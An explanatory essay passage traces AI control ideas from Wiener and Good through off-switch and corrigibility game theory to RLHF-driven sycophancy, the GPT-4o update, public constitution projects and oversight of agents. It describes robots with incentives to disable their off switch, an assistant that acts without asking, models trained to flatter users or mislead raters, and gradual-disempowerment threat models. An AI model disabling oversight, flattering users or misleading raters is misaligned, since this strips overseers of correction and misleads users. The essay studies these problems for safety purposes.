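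Wiener's example of a bottle factory differs a little from that of the apprentice, who is ruined by speed. The factory owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. Bottles pile up slowly enough for anyone to notice, so he could easily have prevented this by having his stock counted every week.

The war game is harder to fix. Wiener thought that armies might use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity might not survive enough of them. It would have to train on a game with rules for victory. Suppose the rules give a point for each enemy base destroyed and deduct nothing for cities lost at home. The machine could then win with a plan that destroys its own country. More practice would not help, because the rules would still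 reward that plan.

Wiener also recalled W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. The magic in the story seems cruel, but a machine could produce the same result without cruelty if its purpose included getting the money but not keeping the son alive.

Wiener therefore wanted people to be sure that they had given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." He made this demand for machines that people cannot interfere with efficiently once the machines have started. Designers can instead keep the machine slow enough, and its actions reversible enough, for people to correct it. Wiener saw a similar mismatch between scientists and science, since fifty years in science are like a day in a person's life and nobody can see far along its course. He concluded that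 using new powers as fast as possible is not always an improvement.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program, reported in 1959 that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. The computer was given only the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of factors with unspecified weights.

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out nothing that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

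Samuel was right that a program's output follows from its instructions and data, but the person who supplies them may not know what the output will be. Someone can write down two 100-digit numbers without knowing their product, and Samuel himself had lost to a program whose weights he had not chosen. His reply therefore does not refute Wiener's claim that learning machines find unforeseen strategies. It also does not resolve the problems of speed and late information, because a machine without a will can still act faster than its owner can follow.

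Samuel's reply supports Wiener on the question of purpose, because a machine that does only what people instruct it to do will follow a bad instruction just as it follows a good one. Wiener had said much the same in 1949, in a draft for *The New York Times* that Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes. He predicted that machines would do what people ask, rather than what people ought to ask. His prediction did not depend on machines having minds. In his 1943 essay with Rosenblueth and Bigelow, even a torpedo had a purpose if it corrected its course towards a target.

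The refutation does weaken one of Wiener's comparisons. He wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and imagined a clever Greek slave who dominated his Roman master. A slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order, and Wiener gave no evidence that a machine does. But his argument from speed and badly chosen purposes doesn't depend on this comparison.

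Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on one of Wiener's articles from the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and accused those who shared them of blaming the computer for human failings. He also pointed out that Wiener had forecast poorly, underestimating how hard it would be to automate factories, where machines need to see what they are handling, and overestimating how long computers would take to do clerical work.

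Yet Samuel approved of a line in the same article where Wiener said the dangers came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener kept this view in his later warnings. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness". In *God & Golem, Inc.*, a short book whose preface he signed in August 1963, he linked power with control, and the judgement of human purposes with ethics. The two men largely agreed that people would be to blame for any disaster. They disagreed about how likely one was, and Samuel's argument about will cannot settle that.

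### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated 1965, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

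Good (1962) had already sketched how to get there. Engineers would start with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With more money they could reach the level of a baby, and with a little more, that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

In cybernetic terms, this is positive feedback, since each improvement makes the next one easier. But positive feedback does not always lead to unlimited growth. Suppose the first machine improves on human designs by 10 points, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before. The total improvement never passes 20 points. If each machine instead adds twice as much, the total passes 10,000 with the tenth machine. Good's definition ensures that the first machine can improve on human designs, but it doesn't specify this ratio, which depends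 on how hard further improvements are.

His proviso about docility would require people to trust the machine's advice about control before they had control of it, even though the machine could alter that advice.

Writers usually leave out Good's proviso, as Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. For example, the version of the sentence in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* stops just before the proviso. The same page includes Good's prediction that such a machine would more probably than not appear in the twentieth century, which it did not.

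Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine soon. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good wrote that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought competition between countries would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over.

Barrat traces Good's paper to artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. In 1960 IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, one of the first such networks, and he came to think that they were as likely as programming to produce an intelligent machine.

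### A new name, and a return to Wiener

By then, the researchers who wanted to build thinking machines had separated themselves from cybernetics. The mathematician John McCarthy introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Decades later, he recalled that he had wanted to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analogue feedback was a mistake, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him.

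This was one man's recollection, and it gives only part of the reason for the name. The two fields' methods also overlapped. Samuel's program, which people still count among the first successes of AI, improved through feedback from its own results. But much of the early work in AI took a goal as given and looked for the best way to reach it, so researchers paid less attention to whether people had chosen the right goal.

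Stuart Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote a standard AI textbook, returned to that question. He and three colleagues quoted Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine at the start of a 2016 paper on how robots might learn what people want. Russell later took the title of his chapter in *Possible Minds* from the same sentence, so in this case Wiener's influence on an argument about AI is documented.

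Russell thought the usual approach to AI was mistaken because people cannot write down everything they care about. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn them from what people do. Such a machine would have an incentive to let people correct it, because it could be wrong about what they want.

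### The off-switch game

Russell and his colleagues used a simple mathematical model to test this reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They began with Turing's remark in a 1951 radio talk about keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and pointed out that a machine may have a reason to prevent this even if it has no instinct for survival. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying switched on would be one of Samuel's subsidiary intentions, because it follows from the order to fetch coffee even though no programmer asked for it.

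In the game, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action would be, while the human knows.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits for a human who never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore prefers to leave its off switch working.

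Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability p. She allows a good action with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so waiting yields:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

This is more than 2 only when p is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. Whatever the exact probabilities, if the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot is more likely than not to be right, it should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would.

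| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring is better if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never better |

A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting for a human to decide, even if she never makes mistakes, and loses if she might make one. As the robot becomes more confident, it gains less from asking, and a smaller chance of human error is enough to make asking the worse choice. The table therefore gives reason to worry that this incentive may not restrain very capable machines.

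Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled the human more realistically, as someone who errs less often when more is at stake. In one version of their formula, someone who makes the wrong choice 12 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10 would do so 45 per cent of the time when they are 1. With the same odds of 0.6 and 0.4, the robot would ask her about the important action but go ahead with the trivial one. This seems sensible, as does their view that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

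They also found that although an overconfident robot is hard to correct, designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible, because it would then ask when it should act and be of little use. Another gap they acknowledged is that the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If it could find out in some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

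### What later work showed

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that the robot's incentive to defer can disappear if the programmers make a mistake. Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, but a faulty program makes the robot 99 per cent sure of it. If the human errs a tenth of the time, deferring is worth 5 and acting only 2, but the robot will still act. The mistake would affect the same beliefs that were supposed to make the robot cautious. Carey argued for machines that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, carefully checked part works, even if the rest of the program is wrong.

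Other researchers relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated the game to cover other patterns of human error. In 2022 Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed that the main result depends on there being no penalty for asking the human. In the example above, even a perfect human is worth consulting only if the penalty is less than 4.

A deeper problem appears when the machine knows things that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a group that again included Russell, illustrated it with a program that deletes files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and they have these values if the code runs:

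| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide from the version alone. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, so the average value overall is 1. That rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The assistant then sometimes runs code that she would have stopped, even though they share the same goal and she reasons perfectly.

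In this example, the assistant could solve the problem by telling the user which code it had. She could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human. But limited communication can make the machine defer less under the best policy, as can giving the human more information or the machine less. Wiener's worry about machines whose workings people cannot follow therefore applies even to a machine whose goals exactly match its user's.

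Recent proposals rely less on the machine's uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) as ranking the machine's aims in strict order. Keeping the off switch working can then rank above the task, so that no amount of success at the task would justify disabling the switch. *The Oversight Game* studies when people should use their limited capacity for checking, and leaves aside what they want.

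These results are proofs about small games. They show which incentives follow from which assumptions, but engineers would still have to show that a trained AI system has the assumed beliefs and aims.

### How much of this is cybernetics?

The cybernetic element in the off-switch game is an open channel for correction. The robot announces its next action, and the human's answer changes what happens. If she has time to think and knows what matters, this solves Wiener's problem of late information, because she hears about the action beforehand.

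The rest comes from decision theory. The robot's stated objective is to maximise the human's satisfaction, and it gives every outcome a number. It is uncertain about the numbers but not about whether to maximise them. It stays open to correction only as long as it calculates that listening has a higher expected value than acting alone. The governor on Watt's steam engine makes no such calculation, because its builder connected the spinning balls to the valve and the engine cannot disconnect them. Carey's small checked part and the strict ranking of aims are closer to the governor in this respect.

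The switches in Ashby's homeostat moved only when a magnet went outside its limits, so the machine did not maximise anything either. If the owner of Wiener's bottle factory had set the factory to keep between 20,000 and 50,000 bottles in stock, it would have slowed down as the warehouse filled, without waiting for him to notice. Some of the danger Wiener described therefore comes from asking a machine for as much as possible when enough would do. But limits prevent only the harms that somebody has thought to set them for, so a factory that never overfills its warehouse can still poison a river if nobody has limited its waste.

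## Ratings and public forums as ways to steer AI models

Nobody can list in advance every limit a chatbot should keep to, because people ask it about everything from tax returns to their marriages. AI companies therefore also use people's judgements to shape language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some people rate answers, and training makes the model give more of the kind they prefer. Others take part in public consultations about how a model should behave, and a company turns what they say into rules or training material.

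None of the projects described here cites Wiener, Ashby or Beer as the source of its method. The mathematics of ratings comes from statisticians who studied paired comparisons, such as Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. The organisers of the best-documented consultation cite theories of voting and democratic deliberation instead. These projects resemble cybernetics only in using people's responses as feedback.

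### How a small preference becomes a large one

Training goes in stages, which OpenAI set out in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on examples of good answers. They then have it answer many questions, score the answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some of the scores usually come from a reward model, a program that has learned from human judgements. To build one, a company shows raters two answers to the same question and records which they prefer. It then fits scores to their choices with Bradley and Terry's formula:

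chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user has a mistaken belief, and raters prefer an answer that flatters him to one that corrects him 60% of the time. The scores fit these choices if the flattering answer's score is ln(60/40), or about 0.405, higher than the correction's.

The next stage looks for the model with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution, in which training multiplies the original odds between two answers by e^(score gap ÷ penalty weight). With a score gap of about 0.405 and a weight of 0.1, the multiplier is e^4.05, or about 58. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model flatters the user about 58 times as often as it corrects them.

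| Penalty weight | Flattering answers per correction | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

At a weight of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. At 0.1, the 40 per cent who preferred the correction have almost no effect on what users read. Each rater only chose between two answers, and none asked for the minority's preference to be reduced in this way.

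The scores stay fixed during this stage and nobody rates the new answers as they appear, so in that respect it is closer to command than to steering. The company closes the loop when it collects new ratings, but this doesn't help if the raters' taste is the problem. If they still prefer flattery 60 to 40 and the company trains the new model in the same way, the odds multiply by 58 again, to about 3,300 to 1. The loop works if the company wants approval, but it moves the model further from honest answers.

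A model that rarely flatters to begin with is safer. If it flatters once in a thousand answers, the same training raises this to about one in 18. A few very good corrections can also reverse the effect, because light training depends on the average difference in scores rather than on which kind of answer wins most comparisons. Suppose a flattering answer beats nine corrections by 60 to 40 but loses by 99 to 1 to a tenth, which is unusually kind and clear. The average difference is then (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) ÷ 10, or about −0.09, so the training favours the corrections. Companies might therefore reduce flattery by giving raters better-written corrections to choose from.

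### How often the scores reward agreement

Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's belief even when it is wrong. To see how often reward models favour it, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

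The researchers then tested whether these gaps predicted behaviour. A model wrote several answers to each question, and they kept only the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic where it had scored correction higher. This supports the mechanism better than a before-and-after comparison would, because the same procedure moved behaviour in opposite directions depending on the scores. The 30 to 40 per cent figure does not measure how often chatbots flatter people in ordinary use, because the researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree and did not test the private reward models that companies use.

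Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the 60-to-40 example, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the gap exactly. But somebody has to detect the agreement first, and a model trained to score well may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out inconvenient facts.

It would also help to know why raters choose flattery. They may want to spare the user's feelings, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, but they have not tested this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that shared working conditions bias many raters in the same direction. Companies often check ratings by measuring whether raters agree with one another, but this would not detect a shared bias because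 raters, like members of a Delphi panel, can agree and still be wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available through ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the new signal.

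Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some experts who tried the model thought it felt slightly off, but the small number of users who received the update in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor check because it measured users' approval, which had also helped to train the model. It therefore could not show whether approval was a misleading measure. The experts' impressions were vaguer than the users' figures, but they did not depend on users' approval.

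Lag was also a problem. Someone who asks whether to leave his job can press thumbs-up as soon as he reads an encouraging answer. If he regrets leaving three months later, nothing connects that regret to the answer he approved. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement on the episode, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Feedback also helped to end the episode. Over the weekend, OpenAI monitored how people used the update, including their feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, a process that took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a release even when the metrics are good.

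### When the model changes the rater

In the calculation above, the raters' preference stays at 60 to 40 whatever the model does, but real users may change their minds after reading its answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who consulted a sycophantic model about a personal conflict became more certain they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers better and were more willing to use it again.

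Training can also teach a model to exploit raters' mistakes. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human preferences did not make the model better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. A company that looked only at approval would have concluded that the model had improved.

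Together these studies cover most of the loop, in which ratings shape the model and the model shapes what people believe and approve of. They do not show that people who have spent months with a flattering chatbot rate flattering answers more highly. If raters' preference for flattery did rise, even from 60 to 65 per cent, the trained model's odds of giving a flattering answer would go from 58 to 1 to nearly 490 to 1 at a penalty weight of 0.1. Nosthoff's argument that platforms steer people through their own sense of choosing would then apply to the raters as well.

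### A constitution by vote

A public consultation can ask people what they want from a model in general, before they see answers that might please them. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public input into technology, invited about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

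*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given unusable answers in a pilot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, insults, nonsense and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

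Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, so that a large group could not outvote a small one. If one group contained four-fifths of the participants, a statement supported by 95 per cent of that group and 70 per cent of the other would have 90 per cent support overall but score only 0.665 (0.95 × 0.70). A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups would score 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have passed, despite having less support overall.

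They set the cut-off where it would give 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic was already using, because they expected training to go more smoothly if the two constitutions were similar. This was a reasonable engineering choice, but it left the result partly to chance. Each statement received about 140 votes on average. With 70 voters in each group, a statement that 85 per cent of people support would score about 0.72, give or take 0.05, so many statements near the cut-off could have landed on either side of it.

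The organisers next turned the statements into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, the training method that Anthropic used, a model follows such instructions to choose between pairs of answers, in place of human raters. Anthropic used the constitution to train the models to avoid harm, but still used human raters' preferences to train them to be helpful.

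Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge (72.3 against 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 against 85.2 per cent). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. It also explained the evidence that the moon landing was real when asked whether the landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

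The model with rules from a representative sample also matched Americans' political opinions less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. This may be because people don't always want a chatbot to say what they would say themselves about politics. The participants had asked for impartiality, and the model declined to give an opinion more often.

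These results come from one model per constitution, so it is hard to tell how much the models would have differed by chance. The researchers also could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. They can still say that public input changed the model without making it noticeably less capable.

### OpenAI's rankings and criteria

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked people about particular answers instead of general rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and wrote criteria for a good answer.

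A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had trained the ranking model partly on human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Model Spec.

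OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes. In one procedure, a model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In another, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against the participants' reasons. The researcher noticed things the model missed, for example that people wanted ChatGPT to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, mentions new guidelines on political content. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It reported changes to the document but no test of whether they changed its models' behavior.

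In *CoVal* (January 2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released about 15,000 criteria from this study, covering 986 requests. Participants had rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). For example, for a question about universal basic income, they wanted the answer to include evidence from real trials and not to suggest that poorer people are lazy. The researchers published the full list, including contradictory criteria, and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request. They acknowledged that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

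Converting such lists into a score again requires choices that no participant made. In the full version, the researchers multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 gets 10 points (5 × 2), the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10. Participants did not see the criteria that others had written, so nobody could support or oppose them.

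To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the group's overall order in about 75 per cent of comparisons, compared with half for guessing. They therefore predict a group's preferences fairly well, but an individual's only weakly. Hitzig and colleagues offer the scores as a way to diagnose models, and state that the criteria represent the participants and not OpenAI. A company that trained a model to maximise these scores would face the same amplification as with ordinary ratings, although people could read the criteria and object to them.

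### The Habermas Machine

The participants in OpenAI's study worked separately. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use AI to help people reach a common position. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate.

Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a reward model predicted how much each member would like each draft. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading drafts. The members rated them and criticised the winner, and the system wrote a revised version for them to judge.

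Across the experiments, with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. The machine's advantage is modest, but unlike a skilled mediator, it can serve thousands of groups at once.

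The machine's task was to write something the members would endorse, and it did not check facts, so it has the same weakness as other systems trained on approval. If all five members believe that a policy costing a billion pounds is free, they may prefer a statement that repeats the error to one that corrects it. If one member knows the cost, they can state it in a written criticism, which a thumbs-down button doesn't allow, and the others will see it in the next draft.

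Lewin's groups decided in the same room, under a leader who chose when to ask for a show of hands. Members of the groups that used the machine never had to speak in front of one another, which protects shy people. But they depended on the machine for their impression of what the others thought. Somebody who changed how the machine weighted their opinions could change the statement without any member noticing.

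### Who sets the agenda?

| | Who chose the questions | What people could contribute | What they could learn about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs in ChatGPT | The users, by what they asked | Approval or disapproval of an answer | How the next version behaved |
| Public constitution | The organisers, who also wrote 21 opening statements | Votes and new statements | The constitution, the voting data and a comparison of two models |
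| OpenAI's 2025 study | OpenAI | Rankings, reasons and criteria | Which proposals OpenAI adopted or rejected |
| Habermas Machine | The researchers | Opinions, ratings and criticisms | How the group statement changed |

ChatGPT users have the most control over what they give feedback on, but the least over how it is interpreted. They may press thumbs-down because an answer is rude, wrong, or correct but unwelcome, and the button records all three the same way. They also can't tell whether the click changed anything.

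The public constitution let people say more, but Anthropic's researchers and their partners set the agenda in ways that participants could not reverse. They deleted a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. They thought their opening statements probably had little effect, since participants wrote most of the final 275. But participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available, before adding one. The first participants therefore voted on the organisers' statements before they could write their own, and later participants voted on what the first had written. Starting a second panel with different opening statements would show whether the organisers' choices affected the result.

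Neither company asked the public whether to build a more powerful model, whom to sell it to, or how much of the budget to spend on safety. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover decisions about how a company is run, and that it could do harm by distracting from those decisions.

### The objection that the public only advises

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a new 79-page constitution for Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and their colleagues worked on it with several Claude models and thanked outside reviewers for their contributions. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects that the document neither mentions the public experiment nor incorporates its lessons. He argues that Anthropic had shown that ordinary people could help to write a constitution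 and then wrote one without them. Publishing the rules makes them transparent but gives the public no authority over them.

Abiri goes too far in treating the 50 per cent overlap between the earlier constitutions as 50 per cent divergence, since an idea that appears in only one document need not conflict with the other. Anthropic's older rules did not mention access for disabled people, but nothing suggests that the company opposed it. A document can also benefit from an experiment without citing it. But his complaint about authority still holds, because even if the experiment did influence the new constitution, the thousand participants cannot find out where.

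Anthropic says that its constitution has final authority over how it wants Claude to behave, so publishing it lets people tell which behaviour is intended, make informed choices and give useful feedback. OpenAI goes a little further in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026). It says it has made many changes because of public feedback, some of it gathered through deliberate efforts to seek democratic input, but staff from across the company approve the final text.

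OpenAI also had a reason for not adopting the participants' preferences automatically. The participants had ranked answers to one request at a time, without necessarily considering whether a permissive rule might let somebody manipulate voters on a huge scale. This is a sound argument against treating a survey as a vote, but a weaker one against sharing the decision, because OpenAI designed the survey. A citizens' assembly that met for several weekends, heard from experts on election interference and debated the rule could consider that risk.

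All of these projects fall short of the test applied to Lewin's meetings, which is whether people can change the organiser's aim as well as their own response to it. OpenAI comes closest in one respect, because participants could compare its list of adopted and rejected proposals with what they had said. Lawfare leaves open whether people who examine Claude's constitution will ever have real power to amend it. A company could grant some of that power by naming the rules that are open to change before a consultation, promising to adopt any amendment that passes a stated level of support, and publishing its reasons if it refuses one. It could also let participants vote on the final wording. Participants could then prove it if the company broke its promise.

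## Whether human overseers can keep up with adaptive machines

A company can promise that its AI will follow certain rules, but somebody has to check whether it does. Checking is harder with AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as web browsers and company databases. Wiener worried that machines would act faster than people could follow. Several recent writers have returned to that worry. Unlike the organisers of public consultations on AI, they cite the cyberneticians and base their arguments on Ashby's law.

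### What it takes to be in control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner was not in control, because she could not have relied on winning.

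Control in this sense means getting what one wants, which may not require command over anything in particular. A delivery company does not steer its drivers' trucks, but it is in control if the parcels arrive on time. Drawing on Wiener, Ashby and later management theorists, Chin and colleagues list four requirements:

| Requirement | How it can fail | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and changing them | People cannot agree on a goal, or cannot drop one that no longer makes sense | A company automates a process at such expense that it cannot afford to change what the process is for |
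| A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting | Information is biased or late, nobody decides, or the action comes too late | Police arrest the wrong person because of facial recognition software |
| Requisite variety | The controller has too few responses or too little time to use them | Courts receive more fake evidence than they can check |
| Subsystems with compatible goals | One part pursues a goal that harms the whole | Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that company policy ruled out |

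Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. A driver who is free to choose his route can get around a closed road, but he can also drive off with the goods. If the company fixes the route to prevent theft, he has fewer ways to deal with closures.

Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control because of AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities), and that such losses have been happening for a long time. This can happen without any machine gaining control. For example, a court overwhelmed by fake evidence can no longer do its job, even though no AI system is trying to run it.

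The conclusion is true, but it follows largely from the definition of loss of control. A broken thermostat also causes a loss of control in this sense, so it is not surprising that a weak AI system can. It matters more whether a small loss leads to a larger one. Chin and colleagues give the example of the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank with five. Their framework helps investigators look for the cause of a failure, but investigators can't use it to predict how many failures a company or a country can withstand.

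The definition also has trouble with people who lower their expectations. Chin and colleagues count changing goals as part of being in control, as when an unsuccessful job applicant decides to retire early. Suppose AI takes over all the work in a town, and the residents gradually learn to want only what is left to them. They still set goals and achieve them. Chin and colleagues would call this a loss of control if the new goals undermined more important ones, but if the more important goals have changed too, the residents are still in control under their definition.

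### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power.

People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without meaning to, because the institutions need them. A state that depends on income tax has a reason to educate its workers, and a government that recruits its soldiers from the population has to worry that they will refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think that this unplanned influence may matter more, and that people underestimate it because they have never lived without it.

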